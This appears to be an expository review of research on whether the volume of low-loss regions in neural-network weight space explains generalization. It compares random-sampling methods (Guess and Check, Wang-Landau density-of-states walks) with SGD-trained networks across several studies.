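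An earlier form of local entropy doesn't appear to be invariant to Dinh and colleagues' rescaling if it uses ordinary Euclidean distance, although Li and colleagues describe it as invariant. In the two-weight network with a cutoff of 0.04, every point within 0.1 of (1, 1) has a loss below the cutoff. The weights (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but only about a quarter of the points within 0.1 of them have a loss below the cutoff.

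### Do the rankings survive?

Fan and colleagues repeated their measurements with different settings. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they found that networks trained on more data have smaller basins, and that the longest sampled radius is roughly proportional to the number of training examples raised to a negative power. The exponent depends strongly on the settings:

| Setting | Exponent | Orders of magnitude lost per tenfold increase in data |
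|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 0.1, filter normalization | −0.18 | 43,100 |
| Cutoff 0.01, filter normalization | −0.26 | 62,200 |
| Cutoff 0.1, no filter normalization | −0.09 | 20,300 |

If the basins were quadratic and every anchor had zero loss, lowering the cutoff would shrink all the radii by the same factor, and the exponent would stay at −0.18. Leftover training loss could explain the change in the exponent. If the network trained on all 60,000 images had a loss of about 0.007, and the one trained on 60 images had almost none, a cutoff of 0.01 would leave the first network's loss much less room to rise than the second's and produce an exponent of about −0.26.

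Removing filter normalization halves the exponent, which suggests that much of the apparent shrinkage comes from growing weights rather than narrower basins. The results with and without normalization would be consistent if the filters roughly doubled in length as the training set grew a thousandfold.

Other settings matter less. The exponent was −0.19 with 50 directions instead of 500, and −0.21 when training lasted 5,000 epochs (passes through the data). On CIFAR-10, lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the exponent from −0.34 to −0.39. Fan and colleagues call these exponents highly sensitive to the cutoff, so the exact values probably don't reflect a general law.

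The ranking of the basins by volume was more stable. The same trends appeared on both image datasets at a cutoff of 0.01. They also persisted on MNIST without filter normalization, although the volumes varied more between runs. The check without normalization matters most for the volume hypothesis because it compares the basins without rescaling the weights.

The exception is the swiss roll, a small task in which a network separates two classes of points arranged in a spiral. Its basins are close in size, and Fan and colleagues report that the choice of cutoff can change which one appears larger. Very low cutoffs also add noise on this task, because some networks have difficulty reaching the required loss.

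## Does training find the networks that random sampling would find?

On small tasks, networks trained with SGD do better on new data than networks found by drawing weights at random until one fits the training data, though the random networks still do much better than chance. With 16 training images of handwritten digits, the average test accuracy was 82.8% for random networks and 96.3% for trained ones. Nobody can repeat this test with thousands of images, because the number of random draws needed grows roughly exponentially with the number of images.

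### Two versions of the hypothesis

The strong version of the volume hypothesis says that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before seeing any data, and the posterior describes how plausible it is afterwards. If the initialization distribution ρ is the prior, the posterior density at the weights θ is proportional to

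ρ(θ) × e^(−L(θ)),

where L is the loss added up over all training examples. The factor e^(−L) is the probability that the network assigns to the whole set of correct labels. If two settings have the same initialization density but total losses of 2 and 5, the first is e³, or about 20, times as likely under the posterior.

If training worked like this, the optimizer would add no bias among networks with the same loss. One kind of network could be more common than another only if it took up more of weight space, so generalization would come entirely from the architecture, the loss and the initialization. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks but use it as a starting point. Langevin sampling would satisfy it in principle if it ran for long enough.

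Under the weaker version of their claim, volume determines which basin training ends in, but not where in the basin it ends. The probability of reaching a low-loss region is then proportional to the probability that the initialization distribution assigns to the neighbourhood containing it.

If "neighbourhood" means the basin of attraction, the claim is true by definition for gradient descent without noise. If it means the low-loss region, the claim also needs the assumption that larger low-loss regions attract proportionally more starting points, as Huang and colleagues' argument does.

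### Separating volume from the optimizer

Scherlis and Belrose also split the odds of each outcome into a part that depends on volume and a part that depends on the optimizer. Let A and B be two regions with low training loss, for example one where networks generalize and one where they don't. Then

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + log [f(A)/f(B)].

P(A) is the probability that training ends in a region A, and μ₀(A) is the probability that a random draw from the initialization distribution lands there. The density f(A) = P(A)/μ₀(A) is the factor by which training multiplies the region's probability. The equation P(A) = μ₀(A)f(A) therefore holds by definition, and the disagreement is about the size of f(A).

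Take the earlier example of two valleys separated by a ridge, with half of all starting points on each side. Suppose that a random draw lands on the floor of valley A with a probability of 1% and on the floor of valley B with a probability of 0.01%. After training, each floor has a probability of 50%:

| | Valley A | Valley B | log₁₀ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a random draw | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2 |
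| Density f after training | 50 | 5,000 | −2 |
| Probability after training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Valley A has a hundred times the volume, but the density term cancels this advantage completely.

Before training starts, f is 1 everywhere and the density term is zero. Under the strong hypothesis, this term would also be zero after training if A and B had the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose propose a weaker hypothesis, that the volume term is still larger than the density term at the end of training. Volume would then determine which outcome is more likely, although the optimizer could change the odds a lot.

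The density term is hard to measure by training many networks. Suppose A has 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than B, and 1,000 training runs all end in A. We can conclude from the runs that A is at least a few hundred times more likely than B. This is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but it could also happen if the optimizer favoured B by 9,997 orders of magnitude. If even a few runs ended in B, the density term would have to cancel nearly all of the volume term, and volume would predict the odds very poorly.

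The density term can also differ between optimizers. Adam and similar methods, which adapt the step size for each weight, often generalize worse than SGD. Scherlis and Belrose suggest, but don't test, that this is because these methods partly undo the advantage the architecture gives to simple functions. Under this explanation, an optimizer that measured its steps by the change in the network's outputs instead of its weights would undo even more of that advantage.

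### Why the strong version fails within a basin

Training doesn't sample from the posterior within a basin, and a quadratic loss is enough to show this. Scherlis and Belrose work out the general case, but two weights are enough for an example. Suppose the loss is ½(w₁² + 4w₂²), so its curvature is four times as large along w₂ as along w₁, and both weights start from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.

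Under gradient descent with very small steps, w₁ shrinks in proportion to e^(−t) and w₂ in proportion to e^(−4t), where t is the training time. At t = 1, their standard deviations across many runs are 0.37 and 0.018, so the trained networks are spread 20 times as widely along w₁ as along w₂. At t = 2, the ratio is about 400.

The posterior has a different shape. When there is enough data to make the prior unimportant, its width in each direction is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature. The cloud should therefore be only twice as wide along w₁, however long training lasts.

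Noise can fix this or replace it with a different error:

| Process | Width along w₁ divided by width along w₂ |
|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | 2 |
| Gradient descent without noise, t = 1 | 20 |
| Gradient descent without noise, t = 2 | 403 |
| Equal noise in both directions, after a long run | 2 |
| Noise variance proportional to curvature, after a long run | 1 |

Noise that is equally strong in every direction gives the distribution of networks the right shape, which is why Langevin sampling works in principle. But the noise in SGD comes from estimating the gradient from a few examples at a time, and it tends to be stronger in steeper directions. In the last row, networks at the same distance from the minimum are equally common even if their losses differ by a factor of four.

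This failure may not matter much for generalization. If all the networks in a basin behave alike, where training ends within the basin doesn't affect accuracy on new data. Scherlis and Belrose therefore keep the claim about which basin training ends in. The quadratic example can't test that claim because it has only one basin.

### Guessing weights until they fit

The most direct test, called Guess and Check, replaces training with random guessing. A guess succeeds if the network classifies every training example correctly. The successful networks are a fair sample of those that fit the data, so the method tests the claim that most of them generalize.

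Chiang and colleagues used it for the comparison with SGD mentioned earlier, which is described in the slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 for LeNet, a small image classifier with somewhat more than 10,000 weights. The network had to separate two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, given 2 to 32 training examples. It is large enough to fit the training images perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

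Multiplying the weights of a ReLU network by a large number makes its outputs larger without changing its answers, so any network that is right on every training example can be scaled to have a loss arbitrarily close to zero. To make losses comparable, Chiang and colleagues normalized the weights of each layer before computing the loss. They then grouped the networks into bins by normalized loss and compared SGD with Guess and Check within each bin. The two methods performed very similarly, and Guess and Check did much better than linear models.

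According to the slides, SGD would do much better than Guess and Check without the bins, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have higher normalized losses. The similarity within bins suggests that networks with the same normalized loss generalize about equally well, whichever method found them. But a fair sample of all the networks that fit the data would still generalize worse than the networks SGD produces.

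For larger tasks, with ten classes and 100 to 1,000 training examples, Chiang and colleagues used two searches that improve a network gradually. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, while Random Greedy tries random changes near the best network so far. The resulting networks again generalized similarly to those trained with SGD. This is evidence that gradients aren't essential for generalization. It is weaker evidence about volume, as noted in the slides, because the result of a local search depends on where it starts and which networks it can reach in small steps.

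### How initialization changed the comparison

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and concluded that a poor initialization had lowered SGD's accuracy. With each method, they found 2,000 LeNet networks that correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3% with Kaiming initialization, the standard method, which scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size. Guess and Check's accuracy stayed about the same, because the scale of each layer doesn't affect a ReLU network's classifications.

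SGD depends on the scale because large weights produce large outputs. If the output for the correct class exceeds the other by a margin of m, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). At a margin of 0.1 the slope is 0.475, but at a margin of 20 it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. With large initial weights, SGD reaches this flat part of the loss almost as soon as it classifies the training images correctly. It then practically stops, while some images are still so close to the decision boundary that a small change to the image would change the network's answer.

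With smaller weights, SGD keeps improving a network after the network has fitted every image. Peleg and Hein showed this by running SGD on networks that Guess and Check had found. Although these networks fitted the data perfectly, further training raised their test accuracy in almost every case. The final networks were about as good as those that SGD found from an ordinary start.

Peleg and Hein infer that the networks SGD tends to find take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data. In the decomposition, this means the density term outweighs the volume term.

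The two methods may sample from different regions, because Guess and Check accepts any network with no training errors, while SGD continues to a lower loss. Random networks with an equally low normalized loss might generalize just as well as those trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein couldn't test this for fully trained networks because the normalized losses of the two groups differed too much. But when they stopped SGD after one pass through the data, its normalized losses were comparable to those of the random networks, and SGD was still more accurate within the same bins. This is some evidence against that possibility, although it doesn't show how random networks with the lowest losses would perform.

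Peleg and Hein also argue that the original normalization can't be used to compare networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). A layer that passes 100 numbers through unchanged has a norm of 10, while one that does the same for 400 numbers has a norm of 20. Dividing by the norm therefore shrinks the wider layer's output twice as much.

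They instead divide by the fastest rate at which the output changes with the image, measured over the training and test images. This reverses one of the earlier conclusions. As networks get wider, Guess and Check gets better within a fixed bin of the original normalized loss but worse within a fixed bin of the new one.

### Width and depth

To avoid the dispute over normalization, Peleg and Hein compared average test accuracies across all the networks that fitted the data. They used LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10.

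Making the networks wider improved SGD in every setting but left Guess and Check almost unchanged. The probability that a random network fits the training images also stayed the same. So, at these sizes, the benefit of width comes from the optimizer. The wider random networks did no worse, even though they had many more weights with which to overfit.

Adding layers, by contrast, consistently made Guess and Check worse, and either made SGD worse or left it unchanged. Randomly sampled deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data. Because both methods tended in the same direction, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and speculate that depth would help both methods if there were more data.

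These results are consistent with a partial version of the volume hypothesis. Without an optimizer, random networks that fit 16 images classify 82.8% of new ones correctly, far above the 50% expected from guessing. But their 17.2% test error is more than four times SGD's 3.7%, so the optimizer matters a lot here.

### Why guessing doesn't scale

If a single draw succeeds with probability p, Guess and Check takes 1/p draws on average. A function that labelled two-class images by flipping coins would fit n images with probability 1/2ⁿ, which gives a rough idea of the cost:

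| Training images | Classes | Average number of draws with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 2 | 4.3 billion |
| 32 | 10 | 10³² |
| 600 | 10 | 10⁶⁰⁰ |

Random sampling can do better than these figures with real networks, because their random functions are simpler than coin flips. But the number of draws needed still rises quickly with the number of images and classes, which is why Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 images. Testing larger datasets requires a method that estimates the volumes without having to draw a network that fits the data by chance.

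The same probability helps explain why guessing could generalize. Pakman and colleagues summarize an argument that treats the draws as a list of candidate functions. If each draw has probability p of computing the true function, Guess and Check stops after at most about 1/p draws, because the true function always fits the data.

A candidate that is wrong on a fraction e of new examples passes n training examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−en) if the base e stands for 2.718 and the exponent uses the error. To keep the two apart, write the error as q, so the limit is exp(−qn). The chance that any of the 1/p candidates is this bad and still passes is at most about exp(−qn)/p. This becomes small once q is somewhat larger than

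ln(1/p)/n.

For example, if p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and there are 10,000 training examples, the error is unlikely to be much above 2.3%. Nobody could make 10¹⁰⁰ draws, but the bound would still apply to the network such a search would find. The bound depends on the probability of the true function, not on the number of weights.

Local volumes are usually far too small to give a useful bound of this kind. Scherlis and Belrose's estimates for the classifier with 3.4 million weights are on the order of 1 in 10^1,000,000, which makes ln(1/p) about 2.3 million. Dividing by the 50,000 training images gives an error bound of about 46, and any bound above 1 is meaningless. The true probability could be much larger, because the estimates are lower bounds and cover only one star domain.

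### Comparing training with a Gaussian process

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, tested the Bayesian claim on larger training sets by calculating approximate probabilities. Their work builds on earlier evidence of simplicity bias. The forum post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* illustrates this bias with the 65,536 possible mappings from 16 inputs to yes-or-no answers. Each point in weight space produces one of these mappings, and the mappings with low Kolmogorov complexity, which a short program can generate, tend to fill larger volumes of that space.

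To compare training with random sampling, Mingard and colleagues identified each function by its predicted labels on a fixed set of test images. They trained networks many times from different starting weights and counted how often each pattern of predictions appeared. These frequencies correlated strongly with the patterns' probabilities under the Bayesian posterior. From this, the researchers argued that SGD behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler and that the optimizer has a secondary role.

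They calculated the posterior from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs for any set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. A network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, because each output is a sum of many small contributions. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two images are correlated, and similar images usually get similar outputs. These correlations make it possible to estimate how probable each pattern of test labels is, given the training labels, without searching for weights that fit the training data. Classification requires a further approximation, because the labels indicate only which output is largest.

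Peleg and Hein object that the approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply directly to practical networks, as do Pakman and colleagues. This seems right as a criticism of the numbers, though the approximation can still be useful for networks of finite width. Its error would have to be checked for each architecture, and Guess and Check is too slow to do that with more than a few dozen training examples.

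The comparison also covers only a small part of the range of basin volumes. A pattern that appears once in 100,000 training runs has an estimated frequency of 10⁻⁵, and much rarer patterns don't appear at all. The agreement therefore covers frequencies that differ by a few orders of magnitude, while measured basin volumes differ by thousands of orders of magnitude.

Any two methods that generalize well should often produce patterns with few mistakes, so their probabilities for each pattern would be somewhat correlated even if the methods had different biases. The best evidence for Bayesian sampling would be that patterns with the same number of mistakes have similar probabilities under both methods.

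Peleg and Hein's result doesn't contradict the correlation outright, because they used at most 32 training images and Mingard and colleagues used thousands. SGD could have a large advantage over random sampling on small training sets and a smaller one on large sets, as density-of-states experiments suggest. The correlation also depends on the initialization measure, as Skalse's point about very small starting weights shows.

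### When do most fitting networks generalize?

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a typical network found by Guess and Check generalizes if a much narrower network could have produced the labels and each weight can take only a limited number of values.

The proof counts the large networks that compute the same function as the small one. Suppose the small network has w units per layer and the large one has W units in each of D layers. One can place a copy of the small network inside the large one and set to zero the weights that carry signals into the copy from the other units. This fixes about wWD weights. The remaining weights can take any value because they don't affect the output.

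With W = 1,000, w = 10 and D = 10, the large network has about 10 million weights, but the copy fixes only about 100,000 of them. If each weight has two possible values, a random network computes the small network's function with a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. By the earlier argument, about 690,000 examples would keep Guess and Check's error near 10%. A bound based on all 10 million weights would require about 69 million examples.

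The count doesn't work for continuous weights, since the probability of drawing any exact value is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the result by allowing each weight of the copy to vary within a small range. They study weights drawn uniformly from a bounded interval and count a prediction as correct if it is within a tolerance τ of the true value. With high probability, the fraction of wrong predictions is at most about

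wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs, where d is the small network's depth. The extra factor d appears because small changes in the weights can add up, or even grow exponentially, from layer to layer. Some small networks are stable enough that the factor almost disappears.

The bound applies to every small network that fits inside the large one and explains the data, so the best of them determines the guarantee, even if researchers don't know which one it is.

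Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, as Harel and colleagues (2024) had done for networks with binary weights. A network that fits m wrong labels can't compute the true function exactly, so the proof adds a component that produces a narrow spike at each mislabelled point. The enlarged network fits all the labels and is still right almost everywhere else. The proof uses these spikes only to show that enough suitable weight settings exist, so the random network doesn't have to contain them.

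If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound approaches roughly W × ε for large datasets, where W is the network's width. With a width of 1,000 and 1% of the labels wrong, the bound is about 10, so the guarantee is useful only when there is very little label noise.

These results concern the share of networks fitting the training data that also generalize, not the networks SGD finds. They also depend on the true function being simple enough for a small network to represent. This dependence supports Pakman and colleagues' view that large volumes result from simplicity bias.

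Alexander and colleagues proved that Guess and Check can also fail. They studied matrix factorization, in which a network is a product of several matrices and has to reconstruct an unknown matrix from incomplete measurements. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 2 and 6 in its top row and 1 in the lower left corner. In general, the missing number could be anything, but it must be 3 if the matrix has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other.

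As the hidden layers get wider, generalization under Guess and Check falls to chance. Each entry of the product becomes a sum of many random terms, so the entries behave more and more like independent Gaussian numbers. Knowing three of them then gives no information about the fourth. Gradient descent can still find a low-rank solution in such networks, so here it is provably better than guessing.

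Adding layers has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others. If each layer multiplied the ratio between the largest and second-largest stretch by 1.5, the ratio would be over 3,000 after 20 layers. The product is therefore close to rank one, and random networks that fit the measurements recover the missing entries of a rank-one matrix almost perfectly.

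The effects of width and depth on Guess and Check are different in each setting:

| Setting | Greater width | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, image experiments | Almost no change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorization | Falls to chance | Approaches perfect |
| Madhow and Wang, upper bound on the error | Weaker guarantee | Weaker guarantee |

The upper bound is compatible with both of the other rows, because a weaker guarantee doesn't mean the actual error is larger. The difference between the image experiments and matrix factorization probably comes from how well the architecture's bias matches the task. A very wide image classifier still tends to give similar outputs for similar images, so the training images provide information about new ones, whereas in a very wide matrix factorization the known entries provide none about the missing ones. Depth helps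 in matrix factorization because it favours low rank, which the target has, but a bias toward low rank doesn't necessarily help a network distinguish a 0 from a 7.

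## What do random solutions look like when there is more training data?

As the training set grows, randomly chosen networks that fit it get closer to trained networks in test accuracy, but results differ on whether they match them. In networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, random solutions are still 5 to 14 percentage points less accurate than trained ones with 600 training images. In some ordinary networks, typical solutions do at least as well as trained ones. Both results come from versions of the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from physics that can estimate how common solutions are even when they are far too rare to find by guessing.

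### Sorting networks by performance

The density of states is the amount of weight space at each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. Physicists use the same term for the number of ways to arrange a system's particles at each energy, and they call its logarithm the entropy. If every weight can take only two values, a network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible settings, and the density of states counts the settings at each combination of accuracies.

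Suppose that 10⁵⁰ settings classify every training image correctly, and that nearly all of them score about 75% on test images while 10⁴⁰ score 90%. Although there are many good solutions, they make up only one in 10¹⁰ of the total, so Guess and Check would almost always find a solution that scores about 75%. This is the accuracy at the peak of the density of states. If training reaches 90%, it must be strongly biased towards the unusual solutions that score higher.

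The density of states has no anchor, so it includes curved valleys, separate basins and all the copies made by swapping hidden units. It therefore tests the claim that most solutions generalize, which the radial method can't do because it measures one star domain around one anchor. However, it doesn't show how the volume is divided, since a single enormous basin and 10²⁰⁰ tiny ones can produce the same density of states.

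Checking every weight setting is impractical even for tiny networks. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, give the example of a single artificial neuron with 100 binary weights. It has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and checking one every nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The Wang-Landau algorithm is a random walk through weight space that becomes less likely to enter a level of performance the more often it has been there. A level here means one combination of training and test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues describe the procedure for binary weights:

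1. Start at some network. Set the estimated density g to 1 at every level and the number of visits to 0.
2. Propose a small change, such as flipping the signs of a few weights, and compute the changed network's accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old level)/g(new level), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, keep the old network.
4. Multiply g at the current level by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and add one visit to that level.
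5. When all levels have had a similar number of visits, reset the visits to 0, replace f with its square root and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Suppose one level contains a million networks and another contains only one. At first, the walk spends almost all its time at the large level, and every visit multiplies that level's estimate by 2.718. After 14 visits, the estimate is about 1.2 million times that of the small level. The walk then accepts every proposed move to the small level, but accepts a move back only about once in 1.2 million attempts. Because the estimates grow exponentially with the number of visits, the algorithm can quickly represent very large differences in volume.

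Once g is proportional to the true density, the walk visits all levels equally often. If one level has a million times as many networks as another, each of its networks gets a millionth of the weight, so the two factors cancel. The fifth step therefore checks whether the histogram of visits is flat. A typical rule requires the least visited level to have at least 80% of the average number of visits per level.

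The large early value of f gives a rough estimate quickly, and smaller values refine it. Pakman and colleagues stop when the natural logarithm of f is at most 2⁻¹⁷, so that each visit changes the estimate by less than 0.001%.

The result gives only the ratios between levels. Mele and colleagues find the absolute numbers by covering all levels and scaling the numbers so that they add up to 2ᴺ. This isn't possible if the walk covers only some levels, but the ratios are enough to locate the peak.

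To save time, Pakman and colleagues split the levels into overlapping ranges and run a separate walk in each. For one network, four walks covered test accuracies from 62% to about 72%, each with a range about four percentage points wide, half of which it shared with the next walk. Walks in neighbouring ranges occasionally exchange networks, which helps each explore. Each walk's log density is known only up to an arbitrary constant, so the researchers shift the curves up or down to match as closely as possible where they overlap.

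The algorithm doesn't guarantee that a walk of practical length will reach every part of a level. Its acceptance rule depends only on performance, so it doesn't guide the walk from one region to another with the same accuracies. A walk can cross between such regions by passing through worse networks, but Pakman and colleagues allowed at most five misclassified training images. Walks getting stuck in one region may not be much of a problem here, since Zambon and colleagues found this was worst in networks with barely enough weights to fit their data, and Pakman and colleagues' networks have at least 75,000 weights for at most 600 images.

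### What the training data change

Mele and colleagues applied the algorithm to single-layer networks and networks with one hidden layer, all with binary weights. One task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They compared real images with random data and with artificial data that matched the images' averages and correlations. They found that the structure of the data measurably affects the density of states, and that simple artificial datasets could reproduce some of the effects.

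But they sorted networks only by training error. Their results can show how many settings fit a dataset, which determines how long Guess and Check would take, but not how well those settings do on new data. Testing the volume hypothesis requires sorting the networks by test performance too.

### Typical solutions in ordinary networks

In *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for networks with ordinary, continuous weights. The networks had up to a million weights and learned to do arithmetic, make predictions from tables of real-world data, recognise images and model language. At low training loss, typical networks generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD and similar methods. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage.

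Pakman and colleagues summarize the finding more cautiously, saying that typical solutions are similar to or better than the trained ones in many of the models. The advantage of typical solutions is larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappears once the network is wide enough.

The method is a variant of Wang-Landau that replaces random flips with the equations for moving particles. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a paper from the same group, write the acceleration of each weight cᵢ as

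d²cᵢ/dt² = −∂S/∂cᵢ,

where S is the current estimate of the entropy at the network's training loss and test accuracy. The network accelerates towards levels with lower estimated entropy. At every step, the algorithm adds a small bump to S at the network's current level, so the longer the network stays there, the harder the equation pushes it away. Friction and random noise keep the speed of the motion steady.

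The equation requires the slope of the test accuracy, but accuracy changes in jumps as individual answers become right or wrong, so the researchers smooth it. If the output for the correct answer exceeds the highest output for any wrong answer by m, the example counts as 1/(1 + e^(−7m)) of a correct answer. A margin of 0.1 counts as 0.67, and a margin of 1 as more than 0.999. Using the test answers this way would be cheating in a training method, but here it only helps the walk reach all the levels the researchers need to measure.

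Continuous weights also bring back the problem of infinite volume. In the grokking experiments, Zhang and colleagues confine each layer's weights to a range wide enough to cover the values that training normally reaches. The resulting measure is uniform inside a box and gives larger weights more probability than a Gaussian does. If the box extends to four times the typical trained weight, a typical point in it has weights 2.3 times as large as the trained ones. What counts as a typical solution therefore depends on the box, and a different box could give a different test accuracy.

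The high-entropy advantage suggests that most low-loss weight space generalizes well, at least on these tasks, which supports one part of the volume hypothesis. It counts against another part, that training chooses solutions in proportion to their volume, because trained networks would then do about as well as typical ones, and here they do worse. In Scherlis and Belrose's decomposition, the optimizer's contribution here would partly cancel the benefit of volume.

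### Does volume explain grokking?

Zhang and colleagues studied grokking, or delayed generalization, in a small transformer, the type of network used for language models. The network had hundreds of thousands of weights and had to learn three rules for combining two whole numbers x and y from 0 to 66. All the rules use arithmetic modulo 67, which keeps only the remainder after division by 67, so 40 + 30 gives 3. They used half of the 4,489 possible pairs as training data.

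| Rule, modulo 67 | Training with AdamW | Typical low-loss networks |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | Generalizes after a delay | Generalize |
| x² + y | Generalizes after a longer delay | Generalize |
| x³ + xy² + y | Never generalizes | Don't generalize |

For the first two rules, networks that had only memorized the training data were rare among networks with the same training loss, and typical ones generalized much better. The difference was especially large for x² + y. So an optimizer that sampled by volume would not have produced the delay.

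Earlier research described grokking as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water, in which the network must cross a barrier between two stable states. Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier. At low training loss, they could go from memorizing to generalizing networks without passing through a level with less volume than the levels on either side. They compare the memorizing network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into their preferred arrangement. In their view, training reduces the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in an atypical state, where it moves slowly because the gradients have become tiny.

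The absence of a barrier on a map of loss and accuracy doesn't rule out barriers in weight space. Two networks that are close together on the map can have very different weights, and every path between them in weight space could still cross a barrier. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the research describing a phase transition used different networks and data, which may explain the disagreement.

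Fixing the overall length of the weight vector at 30, a value known to suppress grokking, removed most of the advantage of typical networks. AdamW's accuracy then stayed slightly below the typical accuracy throughout training. Without this constraint, AdamW also eventually reaches the typical accuracy, so the large advantage of typical networks in that case is mainly over networks that haven't finished grokking.

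Zhang and colleagues also built an optimizer, WanD, which uses the same kind of motion but only the training loss. On x + y, it generalized after about 2,000 steps, as AdamW did, but with almost no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. The length of the network's weight vector rose to about 175, so small weights aren't necessary for generalization on this task. WanD is sensitive to its settings and can become unstable near generalization, and the researchers have tested it only on arithmetic.

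The measurements take a lot of computation for such a small network. Each million steps took about 100 hours of GPU time, so the 60 million steps for x + y took around 6,000 hours. The researchers stopped when the map no longer changed substantially, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with an exact count would be.

### 30, 300 and 600 images

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain why Yang and colleagues' typical solutions did so well while Peleg and Hein's random networks did worse than trained ones. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, and Yang and colleagues had used far more data, so Pakman and colleagues varied the size of the training set. They used 30, 300 and 600 images, evenly divided among ten classes, from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

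Every weight in the networks was either +1 or −1. The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one had 76,282 and a wider one had 151,862. Binary weights avoid several problems with measuring volume because the number of settings is finite, all settings are equally likely, and rescaling a network's layers can't make it look better.

Pakman and colleagues trained networks with BinaryConnect, which adjusts ordinary weights but uses only their signs to compute the network's outputs. They ran Adam both with all the training images at every step (gradient descent) and with batches of 5 to 60 images (SGD).

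To find the typical accuracy of random solutions, the researchers ran Wang-Landau on a window of test accuracies about 10 percentage points wide around the peak. Each step flipped three to nine weights and tested the network on all the training images and 10,000 test images. With 300 or 600 training images, the runs took 11 to 27 days. The longest needed nearly a billion steps per walk, still far fewer than the draws Guess and Check would need.

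Random solutions improved a lot with more data. These are the results for the base network on MNIST:

| Training images | Accuracy of random solutions | Accuracy with gradient descent | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

The other networks and Fashion-MNIST showed a similar fall in the gap between 30 and 300 images, but a less consistent one after that:

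| Dataset and network | Gradient descent gap with 30, 300 and 600 images | SGD gap with 30, 300 and 600 images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
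| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

In four of the twelve comparisons, the gap grew between 300 and 600 images. This happened with both training methods for the deeper network on MNIST, and with SGD for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. These increases of 0.6 to 4.3 points may be noise, since the reported uncertainties in the trained networks' accuracy ranged from 2.5 to 6.6 points. In all twelve comparisons, the gap at 600 images was well below the gap at 30.

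### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

The amount of data probably explains part of the disagreement, but Pakman and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that data explains all of it. The average gap between random solutions and networks trained by gradient descent narrowed from 26.8 points at 30 images to 13.6 at 300 and 10.7 at 600, but random solutions never caught up. The gap may approach zero with thousands of images, or it may level off first.

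Whether the advantage of training shrinks on MNIST also depends on the measure. In the base network, gradient descent's error rate was 41.3% with 30 images, compared with 71.5% for random solutions. With 600 images, the error rates were 11.5% and 25.0%. The gap in percentage points fell by more than half, but the ratio of random solutions' error rate to gradient descent's rose from 1.7 to 2.2. The ratio was also higher with 600 images than with 30 in the deeper and wider networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell in all three networks, so the advantage shrank by both measures.

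Switching from random solutions to gradient descent improved test accuracy more than doubling the training data did. In all six combinations of network and dataset, gradient descent with 300 images had higher test accuracy than random solutions with 600.

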